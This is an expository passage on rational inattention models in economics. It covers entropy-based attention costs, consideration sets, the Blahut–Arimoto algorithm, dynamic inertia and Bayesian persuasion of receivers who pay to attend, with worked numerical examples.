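Hansen and colleagues solve the model explicitly for problems like the running example, in which the payoff depends only on whether the action matches the state. If the decision maker uses both actions, the worst-case odds are the prior odds raised to the power $\xi/(\kappa+\xi)$. With $\kappa = \xi = 0.5$, prior odds of 7 to 3 shrink to about 1.53 to 1, so she acts as if state 1 had probability 0.604.

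| κ = 0.5 | No doubt about the prior | Doubt with ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in state 1 | 4% | 7% |
| Errors in state 2 | 30% | 19% |
| Correct after action 1 | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Correct after action 2 | 88.1% | 82.9% |

Doubt makes her reliability depend on which action she takes. However, an analyst who saw only these figures could not tell doubt from a genuine belief that state 1 has probability 0.604. Hansen and colleagues point out that existing tests of rational inattention assume that the analyst and the person share a known prior. An analyst could get around this problem by repeating the task with different stated odds, because the formula predicts that doubt shrinks the logarithm of the odds by the same proportion each time.

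Doubt can also enlarge the consideration set. At $\kappa=1.5$ a person who trusts the prior always takes action 1, because $\kappa$ is above the threshold of 1.18. If she doubts the prior and $\xi$ is below about 5.5, she pays some attention and sometimes takes action 2.

Risk aversion affects choices differently from doubt about the prior. Hansen and colleagues consider two equally likely states and three investments. The first investment pays 0 in one state and 14 in the other, the second pays 7 and 0, and the third is safe and pays 5 in both. With an attention cost of 10, a person with more doubt about the prior chooses the second investment more often and never chooses the safe one. If she trusts the prior but dislikes risk, she stops choosing the second investment once her risk aversion (the exponent in a standard power utility function) passes 0.2. Above 0.5, she chooses only the safe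 investment and learns nothing.

### A checklist for a relative-entropy term

- Check what the reference distribution ranges over. If it ranges over actions, the penalty is on behaviour that departs from a default. If it ranges over states, count the beliefs. Attention gives a person several posteriors that average to the prior, while caution and optimism give her one distorted belief for each act.
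- Check whether she has a menu. With a single act, an attention problem is worth the expected payoff under the prior and nothing more.
- Check where the logarithm is. In $\kappa\,E_\mu[\ln\sum_a q(a)e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}]$ it is inside the expectation over states, as it should be for rational inattention with $q$ chosen or for control costs with $q$ fixed. In $\kappa\ln E_\mu[e^{u/\kappa}]$ and $-\kappa\ln E_\mu[e^{-u/\kappa}]$ it is outside, and the formula describes optimism or caution.

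## Solving for the information the decision maker chooses to acquire

A modeller who accepts that the penalty represents attention still has to work out what the decision maker learns. One indirect way is to use the expected-log formula to find the best default, then compute the choice probabilities from it. Working with her beliefs leads to the same behaviour and makes it easier to see which actions she never takes and how she responds when her prior changes.

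### Choosing posteriors instead of choice probabilities

Describe her information structure by $\tau(\gamma)$, the probability that she ends up with the posterior $\gamma$. Her problem is then

$$\max_\tau\; \sum_\gamma \tau(\gamma)\Big[\max_a E_\gamma[u(a,\omega)] - \kappa D(\gamma\,\|\,\mu)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\gamma \tau(\gamma)\,\gamma = \mu.$$

As before, the average relative entropy is $H(\mu)$ minus the average entropy of the posteriors. She cannot change $H(\mu)$, so she can drop it and maximise the average of

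$$N_a(\gamma) = E_\gamma[u(a,\omega)] + \kappa H(\gamma).$$

Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, call this the net utility of taking action $a$ with the posterior $\gamma$. It is her expected payoff plus the information cost she avoids by leaving some uncertainty unresolved.

In the running example, let $p$ be her probability of state 1. Then $N_1 = p + \kappa H(p)$ and $N_2 = 1 - p + \kappa H(p)$. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the better of the two has these values:

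| Probability of state 1 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net utility of the better action | 1.000 | 1.063 | 1.005 | 0.847 | 1.005 | 1.063 | 1.000 |

A graph of these values has two humps with a dip between them. Her prior of 0.7 lies on the inner slope of the right-hand hump, where the value is 1.005. Subtracting $\kappa H(\mu) = 0.305$ gives 0.700, the payoff from always taking action 1.

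### The concave envelope

With any two posteriors on either side of the prior, her average net utility is the height at 0.7 of the straight line joining the two points on the graph. She therefore looks for the line that is highest there. That line rests on top of both humps, touching them at 0.119 and 0.881. It is flat at a height of 1.063, so the problem is worth 1.063 − 0.305 = 0.758, the same value the expected-log formula gave. The imperfect signal from the first section, with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, gives a line only 0.001 lower.

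Replacing the dip in the graph with the line that bridges it gives the concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph. With more than two states, the line becomes a plane that touches several humps. If the envelope and the graph coincide at the prior, she learns nothing. Otherwise she learns, and her posteriors are the beliefs at which the line or plane above the prior touches the graph.

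The picture also shows why she never needs more signals than actions. Expected payoff is linear in beliefs and entropy is concave, so each action has a single concave hump. If she took action 1 after two different posteriors, say 0.80 and 0.96, she could merge the two signals and take it at their average instead, where the hump is higher than the line joining its points at 0.80 and 0.96. Steiner and colleagues point out that in a single decision this argument doesn't require entropy, only that she can choose any signal and that a more informative signal never costs less. The number of states also limits how many signals she needs. With $n$ states, any average of the points where a plane touches the humps is also an average of at most $n$ of them, so if there are two states and fifty actions, she can do as well as possible using only two of the actions.

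### Two conditions for an optimum

The weighted logit formula and Bayes' rule give the posterior after each action she takes:

$$\gamma^a(\omega) = \frac{\mu(\omega)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}}{Z(\omega)}, \qquad Z(\omega) = \sum_b P(b)\,e^{u(b,\omega)/\kappa}.$$

Dividing by $e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}$ leaves $\mu(\omega)/Z(\omega)$, which does not depend on the action. So for any two actions $a$ and $b$ that she takes,

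$$\frac{\gamma^a(\omega)}{\gamma^b(\omega)} = e^{(u(a,\omega)-u(b,\omega))/\kappa} \quad\text{in every state.}$$

For any action $c$ that she never takes,

$$\sum_\omega \gamma^a(\omega)\,e^{(u(c,\omega)-u(a,\omega))/\kappa} \le 1.$$

Caplin and colleagues prove that a strategy is optimal if and only if its posteriors average to the prior and satisfy an equation for the actions in use and an inequality for the unused ones. Matějka and McKay had supplied only the condition on actions in use. The conditions are sufficient because the expected-log value is concave in the default, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

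The logarithm of the inequality's left side, multiplied by $\kappa$, is the greatest height of the hump for action $c$ above the plane. If this value is negative, its magnitude is the distance by which the hump falls short of the plane. The hump for an action she never takes does not reach the plane.

In the running example, the ratio rule gives $x = 7.389\,y$ and $1-x = 0.135\,(1-y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are the posterior probabilities of state 1 after actions 1 and 2. The solution is $x = 0.881$ and $y = 0.119$.

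The rule distinguishes states only by their payoffs. If the analyst splits one state into two in which every action has the same payoff as before, the person's behaviour does not change, even if the two new states look nothing alike. This is a special feature of entropy costs. *Modeling information acquisition* (Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto, 2025) extends the optimality conditions to a broader family of costs.

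### When the prior changes

The two equations contain payoffs and $\kappa$ but not the prior, so the humps and the bridge between them stay in place if the prior moves from 0.7 to 0.8. Her posteriors are still 0.881 and 0.119. Only their frequencies change, because the posteriors must now average to 0.8.

| Prior on state 1, κ = 0.5 | Frequency of action 1 | Errors in state 1 | Errors in state 2 | Information, nats | Value |
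|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 12% | 12% | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 0.7 | 0.763 | 4% | 30% | 0.246 | 0.758 |
| 0.8 | 0.894 | 2% | 53% | 0.135 | 0.813 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.900 |

In the first three rows she is right 88.1% of the time after either action, a prediction an experimenter can check directly. But her accuracy in each state varies a great deal. At a prior of 0.8, she chooses the wrong action in state 2 more than half the time, because she learns less when she is already fairly sure. Steiner and colleagues credit Caplin and Dean with the general result that the optimal posteriors are the same for every prior that lies between them.

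A prior of 0.9 lies outside the bridge, so she acts on it without learning anything. In general, she learns nothing if the logarithm of her prior odds is at least $1/\kappa$. For odds of 7 to 3, this gives the threshold $\kappa$ of 1.18 found earlier. If the prior were 0.8, she would stop learning once $\kappa$ reached $1/\ln 4$, or about 0.72.

Since posteriors are easier to find than their frequencies, Caplin and colleagues recommend starting with a set of actions and looking for posteriors that satisfy the ratio rule among them and the inequality for every other action. The person uses exactly those actions when her prior lies strictly between the posteriors, where every action in the set gets a positive frequency. In the example, she uses both actions for priors between 0.119 and 0.881, only action 1 above that range and only action 2 below it.

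### Which actions she considers

Marketing researchers have long used the term "consideration set" for the few products a shopper actually chooses among. Many economic models take this set as given. Here it is the set of actions she takes with positive probability, which the prior, the payoffs and $\kappa$ determine. If a shop withdraws a product outside the set, she gathers the same information and makes the same choices.

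Suppose a safe action that pays $s$ in both states joins the running example. With the posterior after action 1, the inequality becomes

$$0.881\,e^{(s-1)/0.5} + 0.119\,e^{s/0.5} = 0.238\,e^{2s} \le 1,$$

so she ignores the safe action unless it pays more than about 0.717. The prior plays no part in this threshold, as long as it lies between 0.119 and 0.881. The figure of 0.717 has appeared before, as the value of the problem with a 50–50 default. A safe payment of 0.717 is worth exactly as much to her, state by state, as a default that splits evenly between the two actions.

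Oddly, this equivalence means that a small increase in $s$ can change her choices abruptly. At a prior of 0.7, she takes action 1 about 76% of the time and action 2 about 24% when $s$ is below 0.717. Once $s$ passes 0.717, she stops taking action 2 and takes the safe action about 47% of the time and action 1 about 53%. The table gives her consideration set when $s = 0.75$.

| Prior on state 1 | Actions she considers |
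|---|---|
| Below 0.102 | Action 2 |
| 0.102 to 0.455 | Action 2 and the safe action |
| 0.455 to 0.545 | The safe action |
| 0.545 to 0.898 | The safe action and action 1 |
| Above 0.898 | Action 1 |

She never uses all three. When the menu is long and there are few states, an analyst who fits the model to choice data should expect it to predict that many options are never chosen.

Caplin and colleagues apply the conditions to a shopper who knows that exactly one of several products is good, but not which one. Suppose the good product gives utility 1 and the others give 0, and let $\delta = e^{1/\kappa}-1$. If the products are ranked from most to least likely to be good, a shopper who already considers the first $K$ adds the next only if its prior probability of being good exceeds the sum of the first $K$ priors divided by $K + \delta$.

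In their example there are ten products, each with a prior 0.8 times that of the one before, and $\kappa = 1$. The first four priors are 0.224, 0.179, 0.143 and 0.115. After three products the threshold is 0.116, so the fourth prior is just below it. The shopper buys the first product 54% of the time, the second 32% and the third 14%. She learns just enough that whichever of the three she buys is the good one with a probability of about 31%, and she learns nothing about the other seven.

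If the products' payoffs are independent, the shopper ranks each product by the average of $e^{u/\kappa}$ under the prior and considers those above a cut-off. Variable payoffs raise this average, which reflects her ability to learn whether a risky product is good and avoid it if it is bad. Caplin and colleagues' example has a safe product worth 5.5 and five risky ones, each equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. At $\kappa = 30$ the shopper considers only the safe product, at 20 all six, at 2 only the risky ones, and at 1 all six again. At $\kappa = 20$ she takes the safe product mainly to avoid having to learn. At $\kappa = 1$ she takes it after discovering that all five risky products are bad, which happens one time in 32. At $\kappa = 2$ that discovery is not worth the attention it takes.

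**Related products.** When products have related payoffs, no ranking of individual products determines which ones the person considers. In another of their examples, there are two equally likely states and $\kappa = 10$. Action $a$ pays 5 in both states, action $b$ pays 6 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and action $c$ pays 0 in state 1 and 15 in state 2. Action $a$ has a higher average payoff and a higher average $e^{u/\kappa}$ than $b$. Yet the person considers only $b$ and $c$, because $b$ pays the most in state 1, where $c$ pays 0. She takes $b$ only about 3.5% of the time, when she has become fairly sure of state 1.

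The inequality also serves as a market-entry test. Solve the problem without the new product, then check whether the product satisfies the inequality. If it does not, she will consider it. Here a safe product would have to pay more than about 5.10 to enter, so $a$ narrowly fails. A product that pays nothing in state 2 needs to pay only a little more than 6 in state 1, which makes its average payoff about 3. (The working paper's own calculation of the entry cost overstates it, because it uses the average scores of $b$ and $c$ where the values of $Z$ in the two states belong.)

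### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Outside such special cases, the default has no closed formula, so one has to compute it numerically. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972 for problems in communication.

1. Choose a starting default $q$ that gives every action a positive probability. Equal weights will do.
2. For each state, compute $Z(\omega) = \sum_b q(b)\,e^{u(b,\omega)/\kappa}$.
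3. For each action, compute the score $M(a) = \sum_\omega \mu(\omega)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}/Z(\omega)$.
4. Replace each $q(a)$ with $q(a)M(a)$. The new weights add up to 1 automatically.
5. Return to step 2 unless every score is below 1 or within a small tolerance of it.
6. Compute the choice probabilities $P(a\mid\omega) = q(a)\,e^{u(a,\omega)/\kappa}/Z(\omega)$, and from them the posteriors.

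In steps 2 to 4, the person first responds as well as she can to the current default, then resets the default to the overall choice probabilities that result. Neither change can lower the value, so it rises until it converges.

In the running example at $\kappa = 0.5$, equal starting weights give $Z = 4.195$ in both states. The score of action 1 is (0.7 × 7.389 + 0.3 × 1)/4.195 = 1.305, and the score of action 2 is (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 7.389)/4.195 = 0.695. Multiplying each weight by its score gives new weights of 0.5 × 1.305 = 0.652 and 0.5 × 0.695 = 0.348. In the second round, these weights give $Z_1 = 5.168$ and $Z_2 = 3.221$, scores of 1.094 and 0.824, and a weight of 0.714 on action 1.

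| Rounds completed | Weight on action 1 | Score of action 1 | Score of action 2 | Value | Shortfall is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.305 | 0.695 | 0.717 | 0.133 |
| 1 | 0.652 | 1.094 | 0.824 | 0.750 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 1.036 | 0.909 | 0.756 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.740 | 1.016 | 0.954 | 0.758 | 0.008 |
| Limit | 0.763 | 1 | 1 | 0.758 | 0 |

The last column is $\kappa$ times the logarithm of the highest score, which is an upper bound on the value still to be gained. If $Z^*$ is the optimal $Z$, that remaining value is $\kappa E_\mu[\ln(Z^*/Z)]$, which is at most $\kappa\ln E_\mu[Z^*/Z]$. The expectation $E_\mu[Z^*/Z]$ is an average of the current scores, weighted by the optimal default, so it cannot exceed the highest score. A programmer can therefore stop once the bound is small enough.

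Several things can go wrong, and the scores reveal most of them:

- **An unused action has a score above 1.** The solution is wrong, however well it fits the actions in use. Always taking action 1 gives action 1 a score of exactly 1, but it gives action 2 a score of 2.31. In the shopper's problem, a strategy that uses only the first and third products also satisfies every equation for the products in use. The second product, however, scores 1.14 and the fourth 1.03. Caplin and colleagues show that such false solutions multiply as information becomes cheaper, until every subset of the menu yields one.
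- **An action started with zero weight.** Step 4 multiplies the old weight, so a zero stays zero for ever. Restart with positive weights everywhere.
- **A small weight refuses to vanish.** The weight of an action outside the consideration set shrinks towards zero without reaching it. At $\kappa = 1.5$ the person should never take action 2, but its score near the solution is 0.944, so each round removes only about 6% of its weight. The score, which stays below 1, is a better guide than the weight.
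- **Different starting points give different defaults with the same value.** The menu contains duplicates, or an action whose payoffs a mixture of the others can replace, as with a safe payment of exactly 0.717.

The Sinkhorn algorithm, used in optimal transport, pairs two fixed populations by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of a table until both sets of totals are correct. Engh shows that Blahut–Arimoto is a version of this algorithm in which the distribution of actions also improves after each round.

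### Why a continuous problem can have a few discrete answers

A decision maker with limited attention may use only a discrete set of actions even when the state is continuous, such as a firm's cost or the return on a share. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, prove that she does so in a broad class of problems where she tries to match her action to the state and her payoff falls with the distance between them.

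The proof uses the score $M(a)$, now a function of a continuous action, which must equal 1 at every action she uses. If the payoff function is smooth enough, $M$ is analytic, so it can equal 1 at infinitely many points in a bounded range only if it equals 1 everywhere. But if the state is bounded, $M$ does not equal 1 everywhere, because an action far from every possible state has a very low score. She therefore uses a finite number of actions.

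Suppose the state is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the payoff is $-(a-\omega)^2$. If $\kappa$ is at least 2/3, the decision maker learns nothing and always takes the action 0. At $\kappa = 0.5$, she uses two actions, −0.345 and 0.345, each half the time. The action 0 scores 0.991, so she never takes it, even though it is the best guess under her prior. At $\kappa = 0.2$, the best two-action strategy fails the test because the action 0 scores 1.03, so she needs at least three actions.

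The normal distribution with quadratic payoffs, which many applications rely on, is an exception. In that case, $M$ equals 1 everywhere, and her actions are normally distributed if she learns anything. Matějka and Sims show that if the state instead follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very fat tails, and payoffs stay quadratic, her actions fall only on separate points at every $\kappa$. She also learns something at every $\kappa$, because the loss from always taking one action would be infinite.

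Matějka (2016) had earlier found the same pattern numerically for a monopolist who pays limited attention to its own random costs. The monopolist's price stays constant, jumps, and often returns to exactly its old level, as grocery prices do. A fixed cost of changing prices explains why a price stays constant, but not why it returns to the same value. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Decision Problems*, extend the results to an investor who divides wealth among assets. They warn that economists would draw mistaken conclusions if they attributed the investor's few, persistent portfolios to adjustment costs.

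### Repeated choices and inertia

When a person repeatedly faces a changing state, what she learned yesterday is still partly useful today. Steiner and colleagues show that the solution keeps its form, with a separate default for each history of past actions and free signals. The default probability of each action is the probability that she takes it given that history, averaged over states. Someone who knew her strategy and the history, but not the state, would predict her next choice with these probabilities.

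The proof is difficult because learning today changes tomorrow's prior. Steiner and colleagues address this by rewriting the problem as one of control, in which the person sees the state but incurs a penalty for departing from a default that does not depend on the state. This removes beliefs from the problem. At each history she solves an ordinary one-period problem whose payoffs include the value of continuing. She can treat that value as a fixed function of the history for the same reason that she could treat the default as fixed in the one-period problem. The argument requires the cost to be proportional to mutual information. If the cost per unit of information rose with the amount she acquired in a period, she would want to spread her learning over time, and one signal for each action would no longer be enough.

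Suppose the two states of the running example are equally likely in the long run, and the state changes with probability 0.1 each period. If the decision maker cares only about the current period, her posteriors at $\kappa = 0.5$ are again 0.881 and 0.119. If she took action 1 last time, her belief in state 1 has since drifted from 0.881 to 0.805. Her new posteriors must average 0.805, so she takes action 1 with probability 0.9, which is her default probability for that action. When the true state is 1, she takes action 1 with probability 0.985 if she took it last time, but only 0.451 if she took action 2. Her current choice depends on her past one even though she has no habit and faces no penalty for switching.

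An outside observer could easily mistake this for a switching cost. She acts as if action $a$ lowered her payoff by $-\kappa\ln q(a)$, which is 0.053 for the action she took last time and 1.151 for the other. The observer would therefore estimate a switching cost of about 1.10, which is more than she could gain by switching. The estimate would fit her behaviour perfectly but would fail to predict how she responds when circumstances change, because the default probabilities change too. Steiner and colleagues give the example of a bus company that replaces old engines. If the price of engines rises, the company replaces them less often, which lowers the default probability of replacement, and it also checks less often whether a bus needs a new engine. Demand for engines falls by more than a model with a fixed replacement cost predicts.

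Inertia can be complete, as in a two-period example of theirs where both states are equally likely in the first period, the payoff for matching the state is 1 in each period, and $\kappa = 1$. If the probability that the state changes between periods is below about 0.16, the person learns only in the first period and then repeats her action. When that probability is 0.1, she is right 86% of the time in the first period and 79% in the second. She acquires more information in the first period than she would if the two states were unrelated, because it helps her in both periods. With unrelated states, she would be right 73% of the time in each period and switch actions half the time.

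With continuous actions, Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, in *Dynamic Rational Inattention*, find that the person reacts late to some news and early to other news, because she learns about both the best action now and whatever best predicts the best actions later. For retail prices, Costain, Nakov and Rodari (2021), in *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics*, use the link with control costs to build a simpler model that approximates the full solution.

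Because the posteriors are fixed, giving the person free information can lower her attention cost without making her more accurate. Suppose that before she learns anything in the one-period example, a free signal moves her prior from 0.7 to 0.8 with probability 0.75 and to 0.4 otherwise. Both new priors lie between 0.119 and 0.881, so she still ends up at one of those two posteriors, and reaches each as often as before. On average, her choices in each state don't change and her accuracy stays at 88.1%, but her attention cost falls by 0.034.

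Steiner and colleagues find that in repeated problems, free information can even make her choices less accurate. Suppose the state changes as before, $\kappa = 0.5$, and she discounts each following period by 10%. With no free information, she plans ahead, keeps herself well informed, and matches the state about 97% of the time. If she instead sees the true state for free at the end of every period, she starts each one with a belief of 0.9 or 0.1. Both beliefs are outside the range where learning is worthwhile, so she learns nothing more and matches the state only 90% of the time. Her net payoff per period still rises, from about 0.85 to 0.90.

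## Designing information for people who pay limited attention

A person who can choose any signal has direct access to the facts, but often someone else decides what there is to learn. A shop writes the product page, a lobbyist commissions the study, or an assistant prepares the briefing. The reader then decides how much of it to take in, and each unit of information she takes in lowers her payoff by $\kappa$. A designer who wants to influence her, or just to help her, has to allow for that decision.

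### Persuading a judge who listens for free

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a designer whose audience pays full attention. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, and both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so her problem is the running example, with innocence as state 1 and conviction as action 2. The prosecutor gets 1 if she convicts, whatever the truth. He decides whom to subpoena and which tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

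If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits. If he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then raises her belief in guilt to 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that he designed the investigation to get convictions. His payoff as a function of her belief jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and the concave envelope of this function has height 0.6 at the prior of 0.3.

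The investigation maximizes the prosecutor's chance of a conviction by leaving the judge indifferent when she convicts. If she strictly preferred to convict, he could incriminate a few more innocent people without changing her verdict. But her indifference also makes the message worthless to her. If she follows it, she is right with probability 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as if she acquits everyone without listening. At any positive attention cost she ignores it, and his chance of a conviction falls from 0.6 to zero.

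### Persuading a judge who pays to listen

The prosecutor has to send a message worth hearing to get the judge's attention. Bloedel and Segal (2019) assume in *Persuasion with Rational Inattention* that the receiver loses more utility the greater the mutual information between the sender's message and what she perceives of it. The messages are the states in her attention problem, so the sender in effect chooses both those states and her prior over them.

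Suppose the prosecutor's message leaves the judge either sure of innocence or with a belief $\gamma$ in guilt. Since her beliefs must average 0.3, he sends the incriminating message with probability $\pi = 0.3/\gamma$. After that message, convicting pays $2\gamma-1$ more than acquitting. After the other, it pays 1 less. Let $q$ be her overall probability of convicting, and write $A = e^{(2\gamma-1)/\kappa}-1$ and $B = 1-e^{-1/\kappa}$. If she uses both verdicts, the condition on the default holds for each, and subtracting one from the other gives

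$$\frac{\pi A}{1+qA} = \frac{(1-\pi)B}{1-qB}.$$

Solving for $q$,

$$q = \frac{\pi}{1-e^{-1/\kappa}} - \frac{1-\pi}{e^{(2\gamma-1)/\kappa}-1}.$$

If this number is negative, she always acquits. At $\kappa=0.2$, for instance, she ignores him unless $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.56. Raising $\gamma$ makes her listen more carefully, but he can then send the incriminating message less often. The table gives his best choice among messages of this form.

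| κ | Belief after incriminating message | How often he sends it | Convictions | Correct verdicts | Judge's payoff net of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 60% | 60% | 70% | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 47% | 43% | 82% | 0.763 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 40% | 35% | 87% | 0.776 |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 35% | 30% | 90% | 0.781 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 30% | 24% | 88% | 0.758 |
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 7% | 73% | 0.702 |

From $\kappa \approx 0.41$ upwards he does best to disclose everything, and she then behaves exactly as in the running example. Bloedel and Segal find the same tendency in their two-state model, where a sender who cares only about the action provides more information than he would if attention were unlimited. Above $\kappa = 1.18$ she ignores even full disclosure. Nothing he sends can then secure a conviction, because any way of attending to a vaguer message is also open to her under full disclosure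 and takes no more attention.

The judge is better off with a moderate attention cost than with none, because the sender then has to give her information useful enough to be worth her attention. If she can listen at no cost, the information he gives her is worth nothing to her. *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) describes a similar result by Dong Wei for a related model, in which a receiver who will process almost anything gets very little useful information.

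Messages can also waste attention. Bloedel and Segal split the mutual information between the message and her perception into information about the state and information about noise in the message. At $\kappa=0.2$ she processes 0.476 nats, but only 0.263 of them concern guilt. The other 0.213 concern which innocent defendants the investigation happened to incriminate.

### A designer who shares the person's aims

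*Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) models a principal, who could be a teacher, a doctor or an assistant, who cares about the quality of an agent's decision but not about the effort the agent spends processing information. The paper shows that full information is always optimal if and only if the problem involves a single issue. In some problems with several issues, withholding information leads to better decisions, even though the agent could ignore whatever is unhelpful.

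With two states, information can only separate one state from the other, so a prosecutor who wanted correct verdicts should tell the judge everything. At $\kappa=0.2$ the judge would then be right 99.3% of the time. Bloedel and Segal also prove that full disclosure is best for two states, and for any number of states if the receiver has a fixed capacity. A receiver with a fixed capacity uses all of it to improve the decision, as the sender wants. If each nat takes effort instead, she stops when further accuracy is no longer worth the effort, although the sender would like her to go on.

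Withholding facts can make a decision maker keep paying attention. For example, a boss must approve or reject a project that will gain or lose either 2.5 or 7 million, with all four outcomes equally likely. Rejecting it pays nothing, and attention costs her $\kappa$ = 1 million per nat. With full details, she makes the wrong decision in 7.6% of the cases with 2.5 million at stake and 0.1% of those with 7 million. If she gets an executive summary with only "gain" or "loss" on it, the average stake is 4.75 million and her error rate is 0.9% whichever amount is at stake.

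| | Full details | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from mistakes, millions | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Information processed, nats | 0.555 | 0.644 |
| Loss plus attention cost, millions | 0.653 | 0.685 |

The summary hides which projects are smaller, so she can no longer give those projects less attention. She processes more information and makes better decisions, though she would have preferred to see the details. Whether a designer should ignore her extra effort is a separate question about welfare.

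Blurring the stakes does not always help. In a symmetric problem like this one, a project that gains $s$ contributes $s/(1+e^{-s/\kappa})$ on average. This function is convex in $s$ up to about $2.4\kappa$ and concave above that, so the designer gains by averaging stakes above that level and loses by averaging stakes below it. Bloedel summarises the general result in the same way in *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*. The sender gives a definite recommendation in extreme states, where the right action is clear, and full information in intermediate states, where the receiver has to learn for herself.

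The designer also needs to commit to a disclosure rule in advance. Bloedel and Segal show that without commitment a well-meaning sender has an incentive to exaggerate, so the receiver can trust at most the direction of the advice. In the boss's case, that direction is the same as the summary.

### Downplaying and exaggerating

Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei's *Optimal Attention Management* (2020) derives exactly which information to withhold in a problem with three states. A teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may give any answer between −1 and 1 and loses marks according to the squared error. The attention cost is $\kappa$ times the average squared distance between the student's beliefs before and after learning. This cost is posterior-separable but not proportional to mutual information, so $\kappa$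 is not the attention cost per nat.

The student will pay full attention to two different messages only if the difference between them matters enough. The condition is

$$|a - a'| \ge \sqrt{\kappa}\,\|\gamma-\gamma'\|,$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are the answers the student would give after the two messages and $\|\gamma-\gamma'\|$ is the distance between the resulting beliefs. With more than two messages, it is enough to check neighbouring ones, in order of the answers they lead to.

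If the teacher discloses everything, "uncertain" and "true" lead to answers that differ by 1 and to beliefs that are $\sqrt2$ apart, so the student learns all three answers if $\kappa$ is at most 0.5. If the three answers are equally likely and $\kappa$ is just above 0.5, the student stops distinguishing uncertain questions from the others and learns only which way each question leans, and the average squared error jumps from 0 to 0.222.

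The teacher can prevent this by downplaying. At $\kappa=0.6$, the teacher labels about 7% of the true questions and 7% of the false ones "uncertain". This brings the student's beliefs after each message a little closer together, so the student is again willing to tell the messages apart, and the error is only 0.045. If attention takes more effort, the teacher does better by exaggerating, for example by telling the student only whether a question is "false" or "not false", so that uncertain questions look half true.

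| κ | Error, full disclosure | Error, downplaying | Error, exaggerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.222 | 0.045 | 0.167 |
| 0.8 | 0.222 | 0.138 | 0.167 |
| 1.0 | 0.222 | 0.244 | 0.167 |

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the best partial disclosure always takes one of these two forms and that the change between them is abrupt. In this example, the change occurs at $\kappa = 6/7$, or about 0.86. A designer who misjudges $\kappa$ can therefore do harm. For example, at $\kappa = 1$, a teacher who keeps downplaying leaves the student worse informed than full disclosure would.

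Lipnowski and colleagues model the effort of learning about the answer, which suits a student working through available data. Bloedel and Segal model the effort of deciphering the message, which suits someone absorbing what another person has written. The difference matters most when the designer adds noise, because tracking the noise takes effort only in Bloedel and Segal's model.

Bloedel and Segal find that a seller who cares only about sales sends detailed messages to exploit the buyer's inattention, because the buyer's mistakes can be profitable for the seller. Short, clear messages are therefore characteristic of a sender who wants the receiver to decide correctly.

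The entropy penalty cannot guide presentation, because mutual information depends only on probabilities. Under this penalty, a bold headline and a footnote that carry the same message require the same attention. Bloedel notes that under other attention costs, a sender can gain by making the language simpler or more complex without changing the content.

### When the person can find out for herself

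A politician who hears from a lobbyist can also commission her own research. In Matysková and Montes's model, the receiver gets the sender's message for free and can then learn more about the state at a cost, such as $\kappa$ per nat. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which she learns nothing more, because the sender can include whatever she would have found out in his own message, at no cost and without changing what she does in the end.

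Her ability to learn still limits him to leaving her with beliefs at which she would act at once. For the judge, these are the beliefs outside the bridge in the concave envelope. Matysková's 2018 version of *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition* gives the bridge's upper end as $\bar\gamma = e^{1/\kappa}/(1+e^{1/\kappa})$.

The prosecutor's best message leaves the judge either certain that the defendant is innocent or believing he is guilty with probability $\bar\gamma$, so she convicts with probability $0.3/\bar\gamma$. At $\kappa=0.5$, $\bar\gamma$ is 0.881 and she convicts 34% of the time. She is right 96% of the time and incurs no attention cost. Without the message, she would be right 88% of the time and would incur an attention cost.

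The argument requires the receiver's learning to be as flexible as the designer's choice of what to tell her, and her cost function to be the same whatever she already believes. If she could only run a test of fixed accuracy, the designer might prefer to leave her unsure enough to run it.

With an entropy cost, the constraints on the sender are linear in the receiver's beliefs. For each action $a$, the beliefs at which the receiver would take it without learning are those that satisfy the inequality for unused actions against every alternative, and they form a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Matysková and Montes show that the sender needs to consider only messages that leave the receiver at corners, and never more messages than there are states. One can therefore list the candidate sets of messages, discard those whose beliefs cannot average to the prior, and pick the best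 of the rest. Letting $\kappa$ grow without limit gives a method for ordinary Bayesian persuasion as well.

With two states and two actions, the receiver benefits when it is easier for her to gather information of her own, but with more actions she may not. In their example, the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. She wants to choose twice the state, while a more cautious sender wants her to choose the state itself. If he told her everything, she would choose −2 or 2, so he makes his message just vague enough that she chooses −1 or 1.

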